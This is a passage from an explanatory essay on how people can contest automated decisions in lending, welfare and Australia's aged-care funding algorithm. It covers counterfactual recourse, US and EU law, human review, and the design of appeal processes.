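$$\text{score}=0.6\times\text{income in €1,000s}+2\times\text{years at address}-5\times\text{missed payments}$$

and approves anyone who scores at least 30. Marta earns €30,000, has lived at her address for three years and has missed one payment, so she scores 18 + 6 − 5 = 19. The bank tells her that it rejected her because of the missed payment.

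This is true, because the payment cost her 5 points. But she is 11 points short.

| What Marta changes | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clears the missed payment | 24 | Rejected |
| Earns €18,334 more | 30 | Approved |
| Stays 5.5 more years | 30 | Approved |
| Clears the payment and earns €10,000 more | 30 | Approved |
| Clears the payment and stays 3 more years | 30 | Approved |

If she spent months getting the payment off her record and then applied again, the bank would reject her again.

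Now suppose the bank's file is wrong and Marta has actually lived at her address for nine years. Her correct score is 31, so she should have been given the loan. She couldn't learn this from a letter about the missed payment, but she would see the mistake at once in a copy of the data the bank used.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe contesting a decision as backward-looking, because it aims to change a past decision, and recourse as forward-looking, because it concerns the next one. The two often require different information. Learning that she would have got the loan if she were three years younger would not help Marta get the next one, but it might support a complaint of age discrimination. A lender that tells people only the easiest change they could make will therefore leave out much of what they need to contest its decisions.

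Recourse also suits loans better than benefits. A welfare office could truthfully tell the seasonal worker that steadier wages would stop its software from flagging her, but she would have to give up her job to receive money the office already owes her.

### What American lenders must disclose

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her that she missed the qualifying score isn't enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to a free copy and lets her dispute mistakes in it. Neither law requires the lender to tell someone like Marta which changes would get her approved.

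The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, applied these duties to complex algorithms in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The law firm Krieg DeVault summarises the bureau's position: a lender can't excuse itself by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The CFPB withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It also withdrew a circular on the sample forms that lenders use for denial notices, according to a list from the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2025). Lenders lost an official interpretation, but the Act and the regulation still require them to give specific reasons.

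In April 2026, the CFPB published a major revision of Regulation B. One of the three core changes listed in the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* affects what applicants can do with the reasons for a denial, although none concerns denial notices themselves. The CFPB now holds that ECOA doesn't prohibit a neutral rule merely because it hits one group harder. Suppose a lender rejects people who moved recently, and this excludes far more immigrants than others. On the CFPB's reading, a rejected immigrant has no claim under ECOA unless the lender meant the rule as a proxy for something like national origin. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, but Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* notes that state laws and the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, still apply. Rouzer (2026)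 reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two community organisations sued over the revision on 29 October.

Outsiders will also find it harder to compare the reasons lenders give for denying small-business loans. A May 2026 rule dropped those reasons from the data lenders must report, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*.

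### What EU law requires after the Dun & Bradstreet case

The European case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so she had good reason to ask why she had failed.

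The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions about them. Since the SCHUFA judgment of 2023, these decisions can include a credit score that another company relies on heavily. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that this right lets a person demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz notizen). The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

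Giving the person a complicated formula doesn't meet this standard. The court suggested it could be enough to tell them how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. Marta could then learn that nine years at her address would have got her the loan.

American lenders must send a notice without waiting for a request, but the notice can contain little information. The European right entitles people to more, but they have to ask for it and may have to go to court to get it. The Vienna court referred CK's case to the CJEU in February 2022, and the CJEU took three years to answer.

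### Finding the cheapest change

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned the search for useful advice into a mathematical problem. Let *x* be the list of a person's features and *a* a list of changes to them. The aim is to find

$$\min_a\ \text{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=+1,\quad a\in A(x)$$

Here *f* is the decision rule, with +1 meaning approval, and *A(x)* is the set of changes this person can make. *A(x)* excludes, for example, becoming younger or closing half a credit card.

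Marta needs to gain 11 points. If *i* is her extra income in thousands, *t* the extra years at her address, and *m* is 1 if she clears the missed payment and 0 if she doesn't, her changes must satisfy

$$0.6i+2t+5m\ge 11$$

Suppose each extra €1,000 of income takes her one unit of effort, each year of waiting takes four, and clearing the payment takes three. Clearing the payment then gains her 1.67 points per unit of effort, compared with 0.6 for income and 0.5 for waiting. The plan that takes the least effort is to clear the payment and earn €10,000 more, which takes 13 units. Income alone would take about 18 units and waiting alone 22.

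If she can't realistically add more than €4,000 to her income, that plan is no longer feasible. The best remaining plan, at 14.2 units, is to clear the payment, earn the extra €4,000 and wait 1.8 years.

Some people have no feasible plan. Suppose Marta needs the loan within two years. If she can clear the payment, earn €4,000 more and stay put, she will reach 30.4 and just pass. If the bank keeps counting the missed payment no matter how old it is, she can reach at most 25.4. She would then need another lender or a change in the rules.

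Ustun and colleagues' software searches a grid of feasible values for each feature. In their experiments, it took less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest plan or prove that none existed. It can also list alternative plans, which they suggest lenders add to denial notices. The proof that no plan exists works for models that add up weighted features, like the one Marta's bank uses. For more complicated models, they suggest a local approximation that may find a plan but can't prove that there isn't one.

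Ustun and colleagues measure the difficulty of the changes in percentiles. A difficulty of 20 means that a person must move at least one feature past a fifth of the population. The researchers trained several models to predict default from data on 30,000 credit card customers, varying how strongly the training favored using fewer features. Accuracy barely changed, but the models trained to use fewer features left some people with no recourse, and the median difficulty for the rest nearly doubled, from 20 to 39 percentiles. Much of the problem came from a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted. The researchers suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults.

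In another test, the training data excluded people under 35. To change the decision, the median young adult then had to move a feature by at least 66 percentiles, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone. A lender could run the same checks before buying a scoring system, and choose one that gives rejected applicants a way to change the decision if it is about as accurate as the others.

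### When one change causes another

The calculation so far assumes that Marta can change one feature without affecting the others. Suppose she finds a job in another city that pays €20,000 more. The raise is worth 12 points, which would take her to 31, but moving cuts her time at her address from three years to zero, and she loses 6 points. She ends up with 25 and is rejected again. To pass after moving, she would need to earn about €28,300 more.

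Links between features can also shorten her wait. If her pay rises by €1,000 for every year she stays in her present job and home, each year adds 2.6 points instead of 2, so she would wait about 4.2 years instead of 5.5.

According to Huang and Grote, Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues argued in 2021 that advice should identify the least demanding action, taking its knock-on effects into account, rather than the set of features closest to the person's present ones. This requires a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each feature depends on the others. One equation might add €1,000 to Marta's income each year, and another might reset her years at the address when she moves.

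The bank's score contains no such equations, so the bank would have to get them elsewhere. If it wrongly assumed that everyone's pay rises each year, it would tell people in jobs without raises to wait less time than they need to. It could reduce this risk by asking Marta what she is considering and scoring that plan as a whole.

### Why people might be owed reasons

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanation because they need it for what she calls informed self-advocacy. As Huang and Grote present her argument, people have an interest in being able to stand up for themselves when institutions make decisions about them, which includes contesting decisions and finding their way through the rules. They can do neither without knowing how a decision came about.

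One of her examples is Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for low-skilled service jobs. Employers whose software used personality tests rejected him. To make a case, he needed to know that the test was why he was rejected, connect the test with his condition, and show that his condition hadn't affected his work. He had reports from earlier jobs as evidence for the last point.

The argument is especially strong for people who can't leave. If five other banks would lend to Marta on similar terms, she can ignore the first bank's decision. Ines has only one welfare office, so she has to be able to argue with its decisions.

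Some philosophers doubt that this interest is enough to establish a right. Others think most people don't know enough statistics to use explanations, and would rather have independent experts certify that a model is safe, as regulators do with medicines. Certification would help Marta if the formula were bad, but not if the bank had her address wrong.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano argue for recourse on the grounds that people need to be able to plan. People pursue goals over years, and, in Huang and Grote's account of the argument, they can plan successfully only if society is organised in a regular, understandable and correctable way. If Marta knows what will get her a loan in three years, she can arrange her life around it; otherwise, a later approval will be partly luck.

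Venkatasubramanian and Alfano recognise that this kind of recourse assumes the original decision was correct. According to *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), they distinguish it from an appeal, which corrects a decision based on faulty or incomplete data. The distinction matters because advice can make a lender's mistake look like the applicant's responsibility. If Marta has really lived at her address for nine years and the lender's record is wrong, it is unfair to tell her to earn more to make up for the error.

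### Gaming, trade secrets and changing models

Lenders worry that applicants will use reasons to game the score. Marta might give her parents' address, where she lived for years, and gain points without becoming more likely to repay. Huang and Grote add that privileged people often find it easier to game a score, so explanations could widen inequality.

The gaming objection is partly an argument for choosing better features. Marta can't easily fake her income, and if she really earns more, she is probably a better risk. Ustun and colleagues suggest comparing how hard it is to get approved by changing only features that cause creditworthiness with how hard it is when people can also change things like their social media presence. Lenders should also check the advice. The suggestions from one of the researchers' models for a 28-year-old included going from having no payments 60 to 89 days late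 to having one, a flaw that secrecy would have hidden. The gaming objection is stronger for fraud scores, which fraudsters could learn to beat.

Explaining a simple score can reveal trade secrets. If the bank told Marta that she could earn €18,334 more, stay 5.5 more years, or clear the payment and earn €10,000 more, a competitor could use her letter to work out the relative weights of all three features and the exact boundary between approval and rejection. More complicated scores would take many more letters, but Ustun and colleagues mention a crowdsourced attempt to reverse-engineer the German Schufa score. In the EU, a company can't simply refuse to explain. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes closed proceedings for such disputes, where a court can weigh the secret against the person's rights without making the secret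 public.

A lender can also give reasons that are true but chosen to suit itself. Every row of Marta's table that ends in approval is a true explanation of her rejection. If the model also depended on ethnicity, the bank could mention only her income. Huang and Grote call this explanation hacking, a term they take from Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Other explanations come from a simplified copy of the model and may not match what the model itself did. The CJEU's words "actually applied" should rule out plausible explanations that the lender invented afterwards, but someone still has to check the explanation against the model.

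Finally, Ustun and colleagues define recourse for a fixed model, but the model may change before the person can act. Suppose Marta clears the payment, waits three years and reaches a score of 30, but the bank has raised the pass mark to 32. She has planned her life around advice that is no longer true, which is what Venkatasubramanian and Alfano wanted recourse to prevent. The bank could promise to approve her if she makes the listed changes within, say, a year and nothing else gets worse. It would risk making some loans it no longer wanted, much as it does when it guarantees a mortgage offer for six months. A bank is unlikely to promise anything three years ahead, so it should at least warn her that longer plans may fail.

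### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that standard explanations are weak grounds for contesting a decision. An explanation might show that Marta would have scored higher if she had asked for a larger loan. That seems absurd and suggests that the model is wrong about someone like her, but most models are wrong about some cases, and this one may still be right about Marta. They prove that three common kinds of explanation have this limit, even where people's intuitions about lending are correct.

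It then identifies evidence that should carry more weight. This could be evidence that the bank's data is wrong, such as the number of years at her address, or relevant evidence the model never used, perhaps a signed contract for a better job. More evidence can't make an ideal predictor worse on average. But applicants choose what to submit and will leave out bad news, so the bank should ask questions as well as accept documents.

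The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bank could have trained 100 models with the same data and methods, and 30 of them would have approved Marta. The other 70 are wrong if she deserves approval, and the 30 are wrong if she doesn't, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her. This disagreement is a good reason for a person to look at her case, but it doesn't show which models are right, so Freiesleben and colleagues go too far in treating it as grounds for reversal.

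They also want people to be able to test a model with alternative data, and argue that the GDPR may already give people this right. Huang and Grote propose something similar, with a limit on queries to protect privacy and secrets. Marta could enter nine years, see a score of 31 and know that her complaint was worth making.

It is harder to know what to ask about discrimination. A model that rejects a Black woman might also reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. Ten protected characteristics with two values each give 1,023 other combinations to try. Huang and Grote therefore want caseworkers to help people choose their questions, which makes the remedy more useful but much more expensive.

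### Whether explanations help people contest decisions

There is little direct evidence on this. The most relevant figures come from *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), a survey of 168 legal disputes over algorithms. In the cases that had ended, people who got at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while those who got none won 1 of 11.

The gap is striking, but it is a poor guide to what access to evidence achieves. People with strong cases may get evidence more easily, and lawyers may drop weak cases before they count. One researcher did all the coding, and in borderline cases he recorded access if the plaintiffs could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which is close to recording whether they had a good case. Another 17 cases without access were still running. Stewart describes the pattern as diagnostic, not causal. Even with full access, all six cases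 against online platforms failed because of legal immunity.

Most experiments have not tested explanations on people contesting decisions about themselves. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that explanations of what would have changed the result generally lowered people's understanding of a loan tool. But the participants were using the tool to assess loan applications, not contesting their own rejections. A person with money at stake might read an explanation more carefully, or might be too upset to read it.

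The wording of an explanation can stop anyone from acting on it. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under the GDPR, used one in which an applicant would move to "good credit class" if her "checking_account" value rose above 0.50. That explanation may describe the model perfectly, but she can't tell from it how much money to put in her account.

A lender could run a much better test with its own rejected applicants. It could randomly assign them to three groups of 1,000. The first would get the usual letter, the second would also get a copy of their data, and the third would get both and could try out changes with an adviser's help. If the lender corrected 20 decisions in the first group and 40 in the second, chance would be an unlikely explanation. It should also check whether the people it then approved repaid their loans, because some may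 have won because they persisted, not because the rejection was wrong.

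## Making appeal and human review work

If Marta's bank shows her the data it holds on her, she can see that it has recorded the wrong number of years at her address, but only someone at the bank can change the decision. That person might check the software's result before the bank acts on it, or review the case after Marta complains. Either way, the reviewer needs the facts, enough time, knowledge of the subject, the power to overrule the software, and no reason to fear using that power.

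A reviewer who lacks any of these may be unable to help. In Ines's welfare office, he might see her score of 74 but not the letter that explains her situation. If he must review 60 files in an eight-hour day, he has eight minutes for each, too little time to phone an employer. He may not know how seasonal workers get paid, or his job may only be to check that staff typed the figures correctly. Even if he has full formal authority, he may have to write two pages whenever he disagrees with the software and nothing when he agrees. His manager may also ask about every fraudster he let through but never about an honest claimant who lost her rent money.

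### Australia's aged-care algorithm

Since 1 November 2025, the Australian government has used software to decide how much home care it will fund for each older person who applies to its Support at Home programme. An assessor interviews the applicant, for up to three hours in complex cases, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm then sets the funding level and another sets the applicant's priority in the queue. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, the eight levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and a result one level too low can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

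Assessors may correct the answers but not the result. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate inquiry the algorithm doesn't use the notes assessors type in free-text boxes. Assessors use those notes afterwards to write a support plan. One official said the assessor's decision is "to run the algorithm" and confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. So an experienced nurse could describe a client accurately, see that the funding is far too low, and have no power to raise it.

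Assessors could override the tool in a small 2022 trial in which actors played the applicants. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early official guidance also promised assessors an override, but the government removed the override before the launch. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials did not consult on the final algorithm.

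The government had a serious reason for removing the override. Officials said that under the old system, people with similar needs got very different amounts depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, 20 to 25 per cent of home-care packages were at level four in 2024–25, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60 per cent. Unrestricted overrides could bring those differences back. But the department could limit overrides without banning them, for example by requiring a written clinical reason and having a second assessor check the work of anyone who overrides unusually often.

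People requested about 140 reviews a month under the new system (989 by early June 2026), up from about 14 a month in 2024–25 (170 in total). By 2 July the total had passed 1,000, according to Brown, in *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm*. That day the aged care minister, Sam Rae, agreed to allow reviews in extenuating circumstances but denied that the system used artificial intelligence. The Senate passed a bill to restore the override, but the governing Labor party opposed it and had the votes to block it in the House of Representatives.

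On 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the tool and found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the public inquiry into Robodebt, the automated scheme that raised false welfare debts. The first was to provide plain-language explanations and a route to review, and to publish the rules and algorithms, and the second was to have a body audit automated decisions. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce anyone's result.

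He also rejected much of the department's evidence that it had tested the tool. The department cited 22,000 live trials in 2023, but these involved earlier versions and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the department didn't check whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. This weakens the case for an override a little, since an unqualified assessor could make results worse, but it also casts doubt on the answers the algorithm relies on. Orange City Life quotes Anderson as saying the department "may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created.

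Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important for applicants was to change the law so that the officials who sign assessments could replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. He also called for a comprehensive review of the legislation and the rules behind the algorithm. According to SocialMag (2026), his other recommendations included stronger audits and better explanations of how to seek a review, and he saw a need for an independent clinical evaluation.

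The investigation showed that assessors had no power to correct a bad result. It did not show that bad results were common, because it did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or how often people got a wrong one. There are still reasons to expect a fair number. The IAT combines 11 separate assessment tools. If each were wrong in 5 per cent of cases, independently of the others, at least one would be wrong in 43 per cent of assessments, though many of those errors would be too small to change the funding. There is also no public evidence that the funding levels predict what care people turn out to need. One family told Anderson that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

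The department only "noted" the recommendation on overrides and pointed to a narrower process that lets assessors refer results to it in complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms to report in the first half of that year. Anderson doubted that referral would be enough. A referral takes time a frail person may not have, whereas an assessor with an override could correct the result the same day. In November, a Senate committee also recommended letting clinicians override the algorithms at the point of assessment, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

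In June, the government had created a priority route for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases. This was a sensible correction for that group, but people with another fast-moving illness could get the same help only after enough of them had complained. An assessor with the power to override the tool could have helped the first of them. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, along with long waits and rising prices, among the things that often speed up older people's decline.

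### When the software has no place for a reason

Software can steer how an official decides a case even when he has the power to decide it. American disability examiners must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) when they first decide whether someone qualifies for disability benefits. eCAT takes the examiner through the five steps required by regulation on a series of screens. The steps include checking how severe the person's condition is and whether she could still do her old job or another one. eCAT then turns the examiner's answers into a standard explanation, which judges read if the claimant appeals.

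Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that the screens an examiner uses can hide arguments from the courts. If the law allows a line of reasoning but the screens make it hard to use, it won't appear in the examiner's explanation. A judge then can't tell whether the examiner considered the argument and rejected it or never had a chance to make it.

His example is a change in version 9.0 of eCAT, which stopped examiners from accidentally using the Social Security Administration's Rule 204.00 to settle a claim. The change may well have prevented mistakes, but Talbert objects that the agency altered how the rule worked in every case by changing a setting, without amending the regulation. He thinks agencies should publish the design features that shape decisions and treat changes that significantly alter outcomes like new rules, which the public can comment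 on.

Talbert gives no figures on how eCAT has changed outcomes, and fixed screens have the advantage of stopping a hurried examiner from skipping a step. He has better evidence from immigration detention, where Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed "release" from the recommendations its risk software could make. A study he cites estimated that this halved the number of releases.

A box where officials can enter a reason the software doesn't list would solve part of the problem, provided that the reason goes into the record and can change the result. In Australia, what assessors write in the free-text boxes doesn't change the result. If an assessor writes that the daughter who provides most of a client's care is about to move abroad, the client gets the same funding as if the box were empty.

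### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

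A welfare office would probably rely on a law, so what Ines can demand would depend heavily on what that law says. Her consent would carry little weight, and the GDPR's recitals caution against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, particularly when a public authority asks for it.

The word "solely" could make Article 22 easy to avoid, since a bank could have an employee click "confirm" on every rejection. European data protection authorities addressed this in 2018 guidelines by counting human involvement only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Australia's assessors would not meet that standard.

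The Court of Justice closed another gap in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). A bank had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. When OQ asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA explained its methods only in general terms, kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, OQ would have had no one to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker and the bank didn't know how the score was calculated.

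The ruling makes it harder for a vendor and a buyer to each say the other is responsible. National courts still have to decide how much reliance is "strong". A bank that rejects 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score clearly relies on the score, but one that rejects 60 after reading their files could argue that its staff made the decisions.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a rewrite of Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would list the cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also allow automation to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. Marta's bank would no longer have to show that it couldn't manage with loan officers, though she could still ask for human intervention. This change is separate from the 2026 amendments to the AI Act. The present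 wording applies until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt the new one.

The United Kingdom has gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The Act allows most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards. It must inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so having an employee routinely click "approve" shouldn't be enough to avoid the safeguards. For someone like Marta, the main change is that the bank can let software decide first and involve a human only if she asks.

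### Whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes

These laws assume that a human reviewer will notice when the software is wrong. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and found little evidence that people can do what the policies ask of them. Green also argued that the policies give governments an excuse to use faulty algorithms and that they shift the blame for mistakes to the staff who operate the algorithms.

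Several experiments support him. In 2025, Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with the help of a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI preferred one race, they followed its preference in up to 90 per cent of cases. In a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair.

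Other evidence is more encouraging. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made the software show some wrong risk scores. Call screeners didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong. In the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments, one with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people followed advice from an algorithm no more readily than the same advice from a human expert.

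The staff in Allegheny County had an advantage over Wilson's participants because they could check the score against what the caller had said and the family's records. They were also doing their usual job, not an online task. If the extra information explains the difference, a reviewer who sees only the same data as the software will catch few of its mistakes, however conscientious the reviewer is.

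Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis of 106 experiments found that, on average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. Requiring staff to approve every result could therefore make decisions less accurate when the software is good. An appeal is more promising because the claimant brings evidence, such as a payslip, that the software never had.

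The number of overrides can't show whether reviewers are doing their job. If an office's staff change 2 per cent of results, the software may be very good or the staff may be approving whatever it produces. The office could find out by mixing 50 files with known errors and 50 correct ones into the normal workload. If a reviewer corrects 40 of the errors and wrongly changes only three of the correct results, the review is working. If the reviewer corrects only five errors, the review adds little but delay. Green would require a government to provide such evidence before it relies on human oversight, and would then let the public decide whether to approve the system.

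### How many mistakes survive an appeal process

Even an excellent reviewer can help only the people whose cases reach him. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 10 per cent of them appeal, and 80 per cent of those win. The office corrects 80 mistakes and leaves the other 920 in place.

| Share who appeal | Share of appeals won | Mistakes that stand, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 920 |
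| 10% | 100% | 900 |
| 20% | 80% | 840 |
| 50% | 80% | 600 |

Doubling the number of people who appeal would correct 80 more mistakes, while perfect reviewers would correct only 20 more. An office that wants to fix its mistakes should therefore usually start by making appeals easier.

The figures in the first row are close to real ones. KFF, the American health-policy organisation, found that patients and doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of the requests that private Medicare Advantage insurers refused in 2023. The insurers reversed 81.7 per cent of the refusals they reconsidered, which is just under 10 per cent of all refusals. The share of wrong refusals was probably lower among those that nobody appealed, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. But some people with strong cases probably didn't appeal. The same uncertainty applies to denials in the WISeR pilot.

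The success rate of Australia's reviews depends heavily on which cases we count. By early June, the department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests for review. Reviewers changed the result in 132 cases and confirmed it in 92. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and the department found that 102 had no legal standing. The outcomes Liao reports leave the other 65 unexplained. Reviewers therefore changed 22 per cent of all finalised results, but 59 per cent of those they either confirmed or changed. The second figure is a better guide to an applicant's chances once a reviewer reaches a decision. Someone deciding whether to apply would also want to know why applicants withdrew, since some may have given up and others may have got what they needed in another way.

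The government has cited the low rate of requests as evidence that the tool works. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so if that pace continued, fewer than 1 per cent of people assessed had asked for a review by June. But HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026) reports that others in the sector blame a process that older people find difficult and unfamiliar. If they are right, the low rate reflects the process and is very weak evidence about the tool. If one assessment in ten were wrong, then even if every request came from someone with a wrong result, more than nine in ten people with wrong results would not have asked for a review.

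The procedure partly supports this explanation. An applicant has 28 days to ask for a review, according to My Aged Care's *Request for an Internal Review of a Decision Form*. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Guide to Aged Care Law* says that the request must be in writing and explain why the person wants a review. That is hard for an 85-year-old with early dementia who doesn't know which of her answers lowered her funding. A phone call or a ticked box could be enough to start a review instead, and the assessor, who may already think the result is wrong, could start one for her.

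### Keeping the money coming

Ines could win her appeal and still lose her flat if the hearing came four months after her payments stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their benefits. New York had offered a full hearing only afterwards. The court reasoned that people who qualify for welfare may have nothing else to live on while they wait, and that this also makes it harder for them to fight the decision. The state must give recipients notice of its reasons, let them speak in person, question the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer, and have an impartial person decide the case.

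Justice Hugo Black warned in dissent that the government would pay people who didn't qualify, rarely get the money back, and respond by taking longer to admit new claimants. The first cost is real, but we can compare it with the harm that continued payments prevent. In the invented figures for Ines's office, a threshold of 70 flags 120 fraudsters and 380 honest claimants. If each receives €400 a month and a hearing takes three months, continuing to pay the fraudsters costs €144,000, even if the office recovers none of it. Stopping payments to everyone flagged costs the honest claimants €2,000 each, or €760,000 in total.

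Continuing payments until the hearing also gives the office a reason to hurry. It would lose €48,000 to the fraudsters if hearings took one month, and €288,000 if they took six. If it stops payments before the hearing, delay saves it money and the claimants bear the cost.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court declined to extend this protection to disability benefits, holding that the government could end them before a full hearing. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and how much another procedure would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. It reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on financial need, and that medical reports made mistakes less likely. A fraud score that is wrong for 76 per cent of the people it flags would do badly on that test.

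A right to have a human decide before payments stop also has to be built into the software. Australia changed its law in 2022 to give officials more discretion over whether to cut off a job seeker's payments, but nobody updated the system to include that decision, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found that payments stopped automatically between April 2022 and July 2024 without the oversight the law required.

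Continuing payments during an appeal doesn't help new applicants, who have none to continue. An Australian pensioner whose funding level is too low could instead receive the level her assessor thinks is right until a reviewer decides. The government would lose some money if the assessor was wrong, but the pensioner would not go without help in the shower for months.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. If Ines bears it, she has to show that she didn't commit fraud, which may be impossible if a former employer has closed and kept no records. If the office bears it, the office has to show that she probably did.

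A score alone would rarely be enough, since most people flagged at a threshold of 70 are honest, and even at 85 only half are fraudsters. The office would need evidence about her in particular, such as wages she didn't declare.

Claimants often have the best evidence about their own lives, so an office can fairly ask them for bank statements or a tenancy agreement. If Ines has the documents and refuses to show them, the office can reasonably count that against her. But an office that gives her a week to find three years of payslips is treating her silence as proof of something it hasn't established. In the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?*, which arose from a complaint about a family's visas, Anderson wants agencies to accept that an automated output could be wrong and to check it when someone raises a serious question. This is less than a full shift in the burden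 of proof, but it would be a useful minimum for Marta, whose complaint about her address takes five minutes to check.

### Correcting people who never appealed

A successful appeal can also reveal mistakes in other people's files. Suppose staff review the 80 successful appeals and find that the software had misread irregular wages in 50 of them. They then check everyone else the office refused and find another 500 people wrongly refused for the same reason. If the office corrects those decisions too, the number of remaining mistakes falls from 920 to 420 without any more appeals.

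Michigan's review of its automated fraud findings similarly covered thousands of people whether or not they had appealed. Agencies seldom conduct such reviews unprompted. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies* (2026) examined four Australian agencies and criticised failures to remedy large-scale errors proactively.

Files with the same mistake may differ in other ways. A person whose wages the software misread may also have undeclared savings, so correcting her case automatically could pay her money she isn't owed. Reopening files could also lower some people's payments, which would punish them for someone else's appeal. An office could automatically restore payments where the mistake was the only reason for the refusal, have a caseworker review the rest, and promise not to reduce anyone's payments as a result of the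 search.

Australia's health department could start with the 132 results its reviewers had changed by early June. It could check which answers or rules caused the problems in those cases, then look for the same causes in the results of people who never asked for a review.

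## Giving workers and claimants a collective say

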